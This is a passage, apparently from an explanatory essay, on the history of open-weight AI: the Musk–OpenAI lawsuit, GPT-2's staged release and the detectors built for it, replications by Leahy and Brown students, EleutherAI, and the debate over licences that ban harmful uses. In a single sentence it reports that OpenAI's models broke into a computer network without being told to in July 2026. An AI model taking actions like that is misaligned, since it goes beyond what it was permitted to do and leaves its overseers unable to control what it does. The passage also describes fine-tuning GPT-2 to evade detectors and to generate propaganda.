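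Openness became a smaller part of the case as it went on. In a filing shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) said that four of Musk's 26 original claims remained: unjust enrichment, two kinds of fraud and breach of charitable trust. These mainly concerned money and control of the non-profit. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo still raised openness in his closing speech. He argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology or put safety first, as OpenAI's founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions.

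The jury never decided who was right about this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors reached this finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, in less than two hours. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors evidently believed he had known of the conduct for longer than that. His case on the dates was at least arguable, since the judge had earlier refused to end the lawsuit on the same ground, according to the Daily Journal. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, in a statement that appears in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on the appeal had been reported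 by early December 2026. The litigation produced good evidence of what the founders said to one another about openness, but no judgment on whether they had bound OpenAI to it.

### What the cost of computing changed

Alexander has since explained why he no longer opposes openness as he did in 2015. In a note to his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he and other critics did not know then how much computing and training would matter. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who got hold of them could become a frontier laboratory. His old essay depended heavily on this assumption. Although adding a zero to the number of neurons takes only a second, running the larger network takes at least ten times as much computing. People who download an open-weight model today can use it, he writes, but cannot improve on it.

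The correction goes a little too far. People can fine-tune a downloaded model to improve it at particular tasks, and a company with enough computers can use published weights and methods to help build its next system. Sutskever had described the danger as an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, which might fit a government or a large company but not a hobbyist. Someone like Dr. Amoral is therefore still possible, though he would now need a great deal of money. Bostrom observed that governments have some chance of controlling computing power, whereas an idea can spread unnoticed.

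The cost of computing also weakens Altman and Musk's case. An open model gives an ordinary person the same weights as a large company, but not the same number of machines to run them on. If an AI's strength depends on how many copies its owner can run and for how long, publishing it does not create the rough equality that was supposed to contain Dr. Evil. Bostrom had predicted that equal access to algorithms would make hardware more important and tie influence more closely to existing wealth. Open models can still free users from dependence on a supplier, though this is a smaller benefit than a balance of power.

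Bostrom's argument about races holds up better because it didn't depend on AI being cheap. The six months in his example happen to match Alexander's current estimate of how far closed models lead open ones. If a company paused for that long to work on safety, open models would catch up. But its closed competitors might well overtake it sooner, and OpenAI's founders set out to race DeepMind from the beginning. Keeping weights secret therefore removes only one source of pressure to race. The case for Bostrom's worry about shared flaws has probably grown stronger, since few organisations can afford to train a large model and many people adapt the ones they release. He was also right that a company isn't bound by a policy of openness it can reverse. OpenAI closed its main models, then released open-weight ones in 2025 and signed the letter in favour of them in 2026.

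Alexander joked about misuse in 2015 but takes the risk more seriously now. Expensive training offers little protection, because an attacker only needs to run a dangerous model, not train one. Alexander remains neutral because he expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and he thinks governments will ban open weights after the first serious incident. He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that this warning might not come in time.

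## GPT-2 held back and EleutherAI's open models

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to publish it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* describes this as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Many researchers were angry. Six months later, two students published a copy.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had approved of. Given an opening paragraph, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, although it often took a few tries and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's launch post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the abuses the company feared, all of them forms of deception: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked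 or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The post does not mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and did not expect to keep the technology to itself for long. By holding the model back, it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It described the decision as an experiment, in line with its Charter's warning that it expected to publish less, and was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

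### The staged release

In February OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full model's size, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release" for its plan to publish a slightly larger model each time, watch what people did with it, and use what it learned to decide about the next.

| 2019 | Weights in the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
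|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a standard contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Four universities and institutes also studied the larger models before OpenAI released them to the public. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether readers believed what GPT-2 wrote. They gave it the opening of a *New York Times* article, had it write twenty continuations, and showed people the few most readable ones. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found such articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones. OpenAI said that findings like these made it more cautious.

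Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor and let a program choose the texts, as a spammer would. Readers gave the 355-million-weight model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. This time OpenAI drew the opposite lesson, that publishing the full model would do little extra harm because it was only slightly more convincing than the one released in August. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but each release lowers the marginal risk of the next. A developer who always compares a new model with its own previous one could release a series of increasingly capable models without ever asking how much harm all of them did together.

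OpenAI also studied whether software could detect machine-written text that readers missed. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple detector that counted words and pairs of words. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest. A stronger detector, made by fine-tuning a different language model, reached about 95 per cent. But a website that wrongly flagged one human post in twenty would flag 50,000 in every million, and OpenAI thought a working system might need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

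Detectors trained on the largest model's text also recognised text from the smaller ones, but detectors trained on a small model's text did much worse on the largest model's. Defenders therefore needed examples from the big model. The developers of Grover, a similar system that wrote and detected fake news, took their own results as a reason to release big models. In May, OpenAI published hundreds of thousands of samples from each of its models, including the two it was still withholding, which gave defenders examples without giving anyone the withheld weights. Samples don't prepare defenders for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but an attacker can't do that without the weights. In one test, fine-tuning on Amazon reviews cut a detector's accuracy to 76 per cent.

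There was less evidence of actual misuse. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums, including anonymous ones with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no sign that anyone had written code to do it, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had faded by mid-May, and OpenAI suspected that press coverage had prompted it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California did show that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and getting consistent propaganda for each ideology.

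OpenAI's November finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" applied mainly to unskilled people and weaker versions of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forums reveal little about what governments and organised criminals do, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The people on the forums also had only the smaller models for most of the nine months.

### Objections and replies

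Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. She told The Verge, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), that it put academics at a big disadvantage. Universities could seldom afford to train such a model, so they could not study results that a rich laboratory withheld. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied, according to VentureBeat, that the company was being cautious because it was not very confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. They said it was considering access for vetted researchers, and the partnerships that followed partly addressed Anandkumar's complaint. Lawfare judged in October that these partnerships had reduced the advantage that secrecy gives large institutions, though there were only four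 partners.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to work out what withholding GPT-2 could achieve. He noted that it had about ten times as many weights as its predecessor, which took a month to train on eight graphics chips. A developer could therefore train GPT-2 in a month on eighty rented chips for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. A patient developer could buy eight chips and train the model in ten months for about $20,000.

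Howard concluded from this that the world had at least a couple of months' warning, which he valued. In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw is expected to warn the people it affects before publishing the details, and attacks that come without warning, known as zero-days, can do enormous damage. He thought the worst danger, though, was a foreign government spending the $100,000 to influence an election. Withholding the weights would not stop a government, but it would stop the volunteers and small organisations who might build defences. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

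Hugh Zhang of Stanford was more certain in *OpenAI*, an appeal in The Gradient for the company to publish GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once everybody knows about them. Stalin could fool people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done relatively little harm even though schoolchildren can use it. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that researchers would no longer be able to check one another's claims. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI set a release date.

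Eric Zelikman, another Stanford student, answered him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that people have never relied on photographs to communicate in the way they rely on words. He worried less about long fake articles than about short comments posted in bulk to suggest that the public supports something. Fake comments to the US communications regulator about internet rules had been detectable because their wording was nearly identical, but GPT-2 could vary the wording endlessly. If such comments filled a forum, readers might know that some were fake but couldn't tell which, and Zelikman thought people would have to give up anonymity or talk only to those they already trusted.

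Zelikman's argument about deception is stronger than Zhang's, because a general suspicion of text harms honest writers too. But he expected someone to publish a copy within a few months, so he was defending only a delay, which Zhang was prepared to allow. The more lasting part of Zhang's essay is his concession that nobody should make destructive technologies easy to obtain, which applies to a model that helps its user make a pathogen.

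The open-source movement raised an older objection. Mark Taylor, the founder of the UK's Open Source Consortium, told The New Economy that OpenAI's claim was a new version of "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Programmers distrust it because attackers usually find out. By November, OpenAI was using the phrase itself, and accepted that obscurity could not work now that it had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions. However, *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which takes the GPT-2 debate as its example, concludes that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security, since it is harder to make readers less credulous than to patch a program.

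### Two copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced the first well-known attempt to reproduce the full model. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, working mostly in the university's computer lab and on an old laptop. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free through a programme for researchers, and he didn't have to apply formally. On 6 June 2019 Leahy published an 11,000-word essay saying he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

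Three OpenAI researchers talked to Leahy for an hour. He found them friendly, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, who changed his mind. Leahy still thought that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but he came to believe that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built a model that was. He thought a developer who feared ridicule or a rival's copy would not dare to take extra time for testing. On 13 June he announced that he would not release his model.

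Leahy had also discovered that his copy of GPT-2 did not work very well. With OpenAI's help he measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On a test that requires following a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's copy 109. He admitted in *Addendum* that he had made beginner's mistakes in his evaluation, and thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had already published. He said that withholding it was therefore mostly a gesture, though he believed he knew how to fix it and that others might use it as a shortcut. His attempt shows that an outsider with plenty of hardware and the published paper could still miss details that mattered. Such details give a developer some time, but not much when the outsider is a student who has never trained this kind of model before and thinks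 the faults are easy to fix.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, reproduced GPT-2 in August. They too had no experience with language models, and they used free computing from Google worth about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate six months earlier. They adapted Grover's published code and, since OpenAI had kept its training data private, collected their own from pages linked on Reddit. On most tests their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that keeping the model secret offered no protection if two novices could reproduce it, and that defenders needed a large model to detect generated text. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers with technical questions but got no answer.

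The Brown graduate students' dataset remained in use longer than their model. In April 2023, Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the dataset was being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month.

The two cases show the weakness of relying on restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them kept quiet. But secrecy lasts only if every group holds back. If five groups decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is only about 59 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the group with the most favourable view of the risk decides for everyone. OpenAI could not tell how many groups there were, because laboratories treat unpublished work as confidential.

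Google was better placed than OpenAI to slow efforts to replicate GPT-2. Leahy and the Brown team both depended on Google's machines, and Google could have asked what they planned to train before lending them the hardware. The Brown team wrote in their post that Google's help did not mean it endorsed their views.

### EleutherAI

Leahy was soon publishing large models after all. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and afterwards let people use it only through an API. That summer Leahy, bored by the pandemic, joked on Discord, an online messaging service, that it would be fun to build a similar model. Somebody replied, "This, but unironically". In July the chat group became EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers.

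Leahy wanted to support AI safety research, an unusual motive for an open-source programmer. In 2021 The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduced him as a researcher most interested in AI alignment and strong AI. About a year later, he said on an Open Source Initiative podcast that he expected human-level AI quite soon and thought it would resemble the language models of the day, so researchers urgently needed to learn how such models work and fail. Training a large model is enormously expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs far less. If EleutherAI paid for the training, academics and safety researchers without much money could run the experiments.

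The volunteers began with the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text that they released in January 2021. It included web pages, Wikipedia, medical articles and many scientific papers. An anonymous man known as The Archivist stored it on what Leahy called a pirate data service. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* dates the version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights to March. GPT-J, with six billion, followed in June. Google again provided the computing. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion weights and was the largest open-source language model when it came out in February 2022. The volunteers trained it on new machines belonging to CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, in return for helping to test and debug them.

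Pythia, a family of models released in 2023, suited the original purpose best. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile in the same order. It also published 154 versions of each model, saved at different points in training. Researchers can therefore see when a model learns something and whether a larger one learns it sooner.

Leahy defended these releases in a 2021 essay on EleutherAI's website, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that safety researchers need the weights themselves, not just an API, and that secrecy would not keep such models from dangerous people because any well-funded group could train its own. On the podcast, he said OpenAI had done 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper and revealing that such a model was possible. If a few hackers could build one, he said, the Russian government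 certainly could.

The 99 per cent was a guess, and the argument about Russia covers only part of the danger. Solaiman and colleagues had sorted possible abusers into three groups: amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded professionals such as state agencies. They thought staged release would mainly affect the first two. Leahy was right that withholding weights does little to stop a state, but a spammer who could never train a model can easily download one. In a small example from 2022, a developer fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The model mostly produced offensive posts, which were already common there. Hugging Face disabled it, but copies remained available elsewhere.

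Leahy did not think that everything should be public, and he was annoyed when people took this to be EleutherAI's position. He was glad that earlier generations had not banned electricity, but he did not think this obliged him to approve of nuclear weapons. He judged each release on its own merits. EleutherAI's models were much smaller than ones that OpenAI and others already had, so they did not advance what AI could do. The group delayed publishing some of its discoveries and never published others, for fear of speeding up dangerous work. Leahy said that if he had a model with a quadrillion weights, he would not release it, because nobody could know what it might do.

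This position is coherent, but it depends on someone knowing where the line is. It is also in tension with what Leahy had decided in 2019. When OpenAI again cited safety as a reason for withholding a model, his group again worked to give people something like it. He would presumably answer that EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, which is true, but the group had also made it easier for others to try. Leahy allowed on the podcast that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea".

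### Leahy's departure

In 2022 Leahy and Sid Black, another of EleutherAI's founders, set up Conjecture, a for-profit, investor-backed company for safety research. Its policy was to keep private any finding that might speed up the arrival of AGI. In March 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff. Its funders included Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose businesses were built around open models. The same month Leahy signed an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

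Connor Leahy has since urged governments to set strict limits on AI development. According to his encyclopedia entry, he ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. EleutherAI kept publishing its models, data and methods, and later studied how to make open models safer by filtering their training data.

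Leahy says that founding Conjecture did not reflect any deep change in his views on open source, since EleutherAI under his leadership had never favoured releasing everything. The record mostly supports him. He had worried about dangerous models in 2019 and said in the podcast interview that somebody would eventually build one. But his view of how soon that would happen changed, and this changed which measures he thought were sufficient. A volunteer group can decline to publish its own work, but it can't stop Google or OpenAI from training a larger model. Someone who expects the training itself to be dangerous, whoever holds the weights, has to ask for laws. EleutherAI's remaining members could agree with him about the value of studying models in the open and still see no reason to join his campaign for such laws.

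### What the release of GPT-2 proved

People who think that safety researchers exaggerate often cite GPT-2, since OpenAI finally published it and no disaster followed. That is fair evidence about GPT-2 but poor evidence about models that can do things few people can. GPT-2 wrote passable prose that someone had to sort through, and people could already be hired cheaply to write propaganda and spam. None of the fears in the launch post involved breaking into a computer network, which OpenAI's models did without being told to in July 2026. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked on the 2019 decision and later moved to Anthropic, looks back on it. Clark compares predictions about AI to bets on the stock market, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still be ruined by getting the timing wrong.

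The episode showed that withholding a model delays public access for a limited time, though the length of the delay varies. GPT-2 stayed out of public hands for six months. Latent Space counts ten months between GPT-3 and its open alternative, GPT-Neo, but GPT-Neo was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size and slightly smaller than the GPT-2 that anyone could already download. Open models as large as GPT-3 appeared only in 2022, two years after it, and they came from well-funded organisations such as Meta because two students with borrowed chips could not have built them. As models grew more expensive, withholding them worked for longer, until companies with enough money to train comparable ones chose to give them away. The cost of training a model with a given ability then keeps falling. By 2024 a programmer could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024,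 *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. OpenAI and its partners used nine months to build a detector for GPT-2's text, study how readers responded to that text, and begin work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body. Several other laboratories also held back their larger models. Some had published models bigger than GPT-2 by November, and OpenAI said it completed its plan partly to give future developers an example of a full staged release. Nobody produced the international agreements that Zelikman had wanted.

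GPT-2's release also didn't test staged release under pressure. No stage turned up an alarming result, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped. Stopping would have protected only the models it had not yet published. The method also requires a developer to keep control of the weights between stages. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The company first offered the model as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

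## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Staged release controls when people get a model, but not what they do with it afterwards. Some researchers hoped to control use with a licence that would let anyone download, change and share the model, except for a list of harmful purposes. The proposal started an argument inside the open-source movement, mostly between people who agreed that developers should publish their models.

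### The BLOOM licence

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for licences that restrict harmful uses, partly because the alternatives were limited. Companies had published ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation takes years. A developer could withhold a model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but that also kept it from honest users. Developers could start using licences immediately. A licence is an owner's permission to use something, so the owner can attach conditions and sue anyone who breaks them.

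Several of their sample clauses are meant to prevent accidental harm more than deliberate misuse. One weather-forecasting model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and performed very badly elsewhere, so they drafted a term forbidding its use in other regions. Another model captioned images and always gave objects a name, even if they were absent from its training data, so they suggested forbidding its use to describe surroundings to blind people.

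The best-known early licence of this kind covers BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, a research collaboration associated with Hugging Face. BigScience (2022) called it a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. The preamble mentions racial discrimination, the handling of sensitive information, and the small number of companies and institutions that can build such models. The licence grants everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute BLOOM, but forbids thirteen kinds of use. Nobody may use it to break the law, exploit minors, harass or impersonate people, spread falsehoods or personal information to harm someone, or publish machine-written text without saying so. Nor may anyone use it to give medical advice or make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Other clauses forbid discrimination, manipulation of vulnerable groups,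 and uses in policing, immigration and asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime.

The list covers weapons and computer intrusion only where the ban on illegal uses applies to them. It reflects the concerns of researchers who study bias and surveillance, which overlap only partly with those of the AI safety community.

Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative must supply a copy of the licence, write the restrictions into any agreement with the next user as an "enforceable provision", and require their own users to comply. Offering the model through an API counts as passing it on. A derivative can be a fine-tuned version or a separate model trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like it, a technique called distillation. BigScience passed on its prohibitions by a method that Contractor and colleagues compare to the GNU licence, which requires people who distribute a modified program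 to pass on the freedoms they received.

Supporters thought these licences reconciled openness with responsibility because they gave worried developers a reason to publish. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers without lawyers often had to choose between releasing their work with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the co-authors, had helped to copy GPT-2 in 2019. An "OpenRAIL" licence restricts harmful uses but otherwise allows unlimited use, modification and sharing, so a research-only licence does not qualify.

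These licences spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues found that they covered 1 per cent of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24 per cent, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Only the Apache licence, a conventional open-source one, was more common, though RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. The count probably overstates how many developers chose to restrict use, because much of the growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people who published modified versions of it had to keep its restrictions.

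### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

A RAIL licence conflicts with the definitions used by both branches of the movement. The GNU Project's definition of free software includes freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for software licences, forbids discrimination against persons or groups and against "fields of endeavor". The licence for JSON, a common data format, had already raised the same problem by requiring people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that those words are enough to stop the licence being open source, and add that most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil.

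Richard Stallman had already rejected such terms in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, an essay that the GNU Project dates to 2012. He argues that a licence forbidding torture would not stop a state that tortures people, because the licensor would have to sue in that state's courts, and the state would ignore the licence and have the case dismissed. A term against fraud would add nothing in a country where fraud is already a crime.

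Stallman would object even if the terms could be enforced, because people disagree about what is harmful. The animal-rights group PETA had proposed a licence against causing pain to vertebrates, for example, while Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He argues that if each developer could impose their own moral rules, an operating system with hundreds of components would carry hundreds of prohibitions. Nobody could rely on it for any job, and most users would turn to proprietary software. He also thinks developers have no more right to this power than a pen manufacturer has to control what its customers write.

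BLOOM's licence soon provided an example of the disagreement he had in mind. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that a BigScience member opened on Hugging Face, a researcher objected to the clause requiring machine-written text to be labelled. He worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking prose so that people could get them past a censor, and a label would give the method away. The rule against deceiving readers therefore also prohibited this way of evading censorship, which the drafters had presumably not intended.

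Stallman's prediction that restrictions would accumulate has partly come true. McDuff and colleagues found 22 different restrictions across seven licences, and warned that a developer who combines components under several of these licences will probably have to obey the strictest terms. They proposed standard wording and a licence generator, which would make the terms easier to read, but a user would still have to check every component.

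Stallman says in the essay that developers who dislike a use can decline to write the features for it. This fits AI less well, because the developers of a language model do not write its abilities one by one. They choose the training data, and the model learns skills they never planned along with the ones they wanted. Removing dangerous material from the data is the nearest equivalent to leaving out a feature, but it is much less precise.

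### Who can enforce a restriction

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes software licences, examined Open RAIL-M, a version of the BLOOM licence that other developers could use. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagined that BigScience released a model, a company improved it, and somebody used the company's version to harass him. He could not tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. The licence requires distributors to make its restrictions enforceable, but he found no clear duty to enforce them. He thought the drafters could have given victims an explicit right to sue, and wondered whether some developers mainly wanted to feel less guilty about publishing.

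Licences on model weights may also be hard to enforce. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover the weights, because a court could regard them as purely functional. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from an unofficial copy with the licence removed may not have agreed to one.

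This weakness affects some open-source licences too. The GNU licence relies on copyright to make people share their modifications, so it might not bind anyone if a developer applied it to weights. A permissive licence would lose much less, because it allows what people could do anyway if copyright didn't apply.

Almost all licences for open image generators forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many users openly broke this rule, which gave developers a good opportunity to test their restrictions. Yet by December 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but under California law rather than the licences. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, not companies,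 should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

The Open Source Initiative held a panel on these questions in October 2022 with Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on its board, and Danish Contractor, who chaired the RAIL initiative. In the transcript, *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, Chestek doubts that developers will spend much money on lawsuits that may achieve nothing. She says people constantly break the GNU licence and its licensors seldom act. Contractor replies that every licence has this problem and that many people misuse a model without meaning to. Another panellist, Adrin Jalali of Hugging Face, thinks harm is mainly a matter for regulation, because some acts are wrong whether or not the developer minds.

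Contractor's side has a good argument that restrictions can work on organisations that want to obey the law and are considering something questionable but legal. Large organisations have lawyers who read software licences and will often advise against breaking one even if a lawsuit is unlikely. A hospital might therefore decide not to use BLOOM for medical advice. Stallman's example of the torturing state is also extreme, since a city police department that buys software through a legal office is easier to influence than a secret service.

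Licences that forbid harmful uses do very little to stop an anonymous misuser. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it cannot reach a copy on somebody's own computer. It would not know what that person was doing or whom to sue, and the person might have no money to pay damages. Someone who plans to make a weapon has already accepted the risk of prison. Use restrictions therefore offered little to safety researchers who feared catastrophic misuse, and they violated a principle the open-source movement considered essential.

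*On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's own site, was more sympathetic. It observed that the creators of the RAIL licence more or less took openness for granted and focused on enforcing responsible behaviour. Sharing had been the central issue in earlier open projects such as Wikipedia, but developers of open AI were treating responsible use as equally important from the beginning.

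### Meta's Llama licence

Meta combined restrictions on harm with restrictions on competitors. In July 2023, after an earlier Llama model had leaked, it released Llama 2 under its own "community licence". Most people could use the model commercially for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. According to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race*, the Llama 4 licence keeps this threshold and lets Meta grant or refuse permission "in its sole discretion".

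The threshold has no obvious connection to safety. Only the largest technology companies have that many users, and they are easier to identify and sue than anyone else who might download the model. The Llama 2 licence also restricted rival model developers. According to McDuff and colleagues, people could build derivatives of Llama 2 on the same terms but could not use it to build other models. Henderson and Lemley think courts would be even less likely to enforce terms against competition than terms against harm.

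Meta put its restrictions on harm in an acceptable-use policy, which shares many prohibitions with BLOOM's licence, including those on discrimination, harassment and disinformation. The policy goes further on physical danger. McDuff and colleagues list its restrictions on military weapons, nuclear proliferation and activities that risk death or injury. It also requires developers to tell their users about any known dangers of their systems. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited the policy as evidence of responsible practice.

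Meta called Llama open source, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared it to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. The Open Source Initiative rejected the label soon after Llama 2 came out. The licence fails the Open Source Definition on two counts, because its user threshold discriminates against a group of users and its acceptable-use policy discriminates against fields of endeavour. The Initiative would have had to object to the policy even if Meta had written it purely for safety. It also had practical reasons to defend the term, since people who see "open source" on a program expect to be able to use it without asking a lawyer, and in Europe the label can reduce a developer's legal duties.

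An article in The Regulatory Review also objects that Meta does not publish its training data. The article opposes open-source AI in general, which it compares to a Ferrari engine without brakes. It therefore criticises Llama as too open to be safe, even though it also argues that Llama is not open enough to be called open source.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Definition is a test for software licences, and it does not settle what a developer has to publish for a model to count as open. The Initiative dealt with this in October 2024 with the first version of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires three things:

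- **Weights:** the developer must release them on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them.
- **Code:** the developer must release the programs for preparing the data and for training and running the model, under open-source licences.
- **Data:** the developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must say where others can get any data that are available publicly or for a fee.

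BLOOM does not meet all three requirements because of its use restrictions, although BigScience published much more about its training than most developers do. Llama falls short because of its licence and its data. None of the requirements concerns safety, so a model that would help anyone attack a power station could meet them all.

The requirement for data caused the most trouble, because it asks only for a description of the training data, and many people had expected it to require the data themselves. The Initiative accepted a description because developers often cannot lawfully publish the data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to put the records online. Similarly, a court might permit a developer to train on a copyrighted book but not to distribute copies. Developers could limit themselves to material that anyone may share, but Chestek had warned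 at the 2022 panel that such material might not train a good model. The Initiative feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche.

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, took a stricter view, saying in the same month that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and the scripts for processing them also respected the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have a good moral reason to withhold medical records, but would still call the application nonfree. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, argued that the new definition eroded the meaning of "open source".

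Advocates of open data were disappointed too, because a description of a dataset does not meet Open Knowledge's standard, which requires that people can use, modify and share the data itself. Developers who keep their data secret for commercial reasons can also use an exception that the Initiative meant for hospitals. Jalali had pointed out at the panel that large models memorise some of their training data, and that people can extract it from the weights. If the data are too sensitive to publish, the weights may be too.

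The critics are right that a description cannot replace the data for some kinds of research. For example, researchers needed Olmo's full dataset for their experiment on memorising and forgetting. The Open Source Initiative praised that experiment in September 2026 to illustrate the advantages of open-source AI, although its own definition does not require developers to release the full dataset. The difference matters less for rebuilding a model, because few people could afford to train a large one even with all the data.

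### Kimi K3 and the cost of giving models away

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its licence stricter as its models became more popular (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, but added a condition. A company had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or brought in more than $20 million a month.

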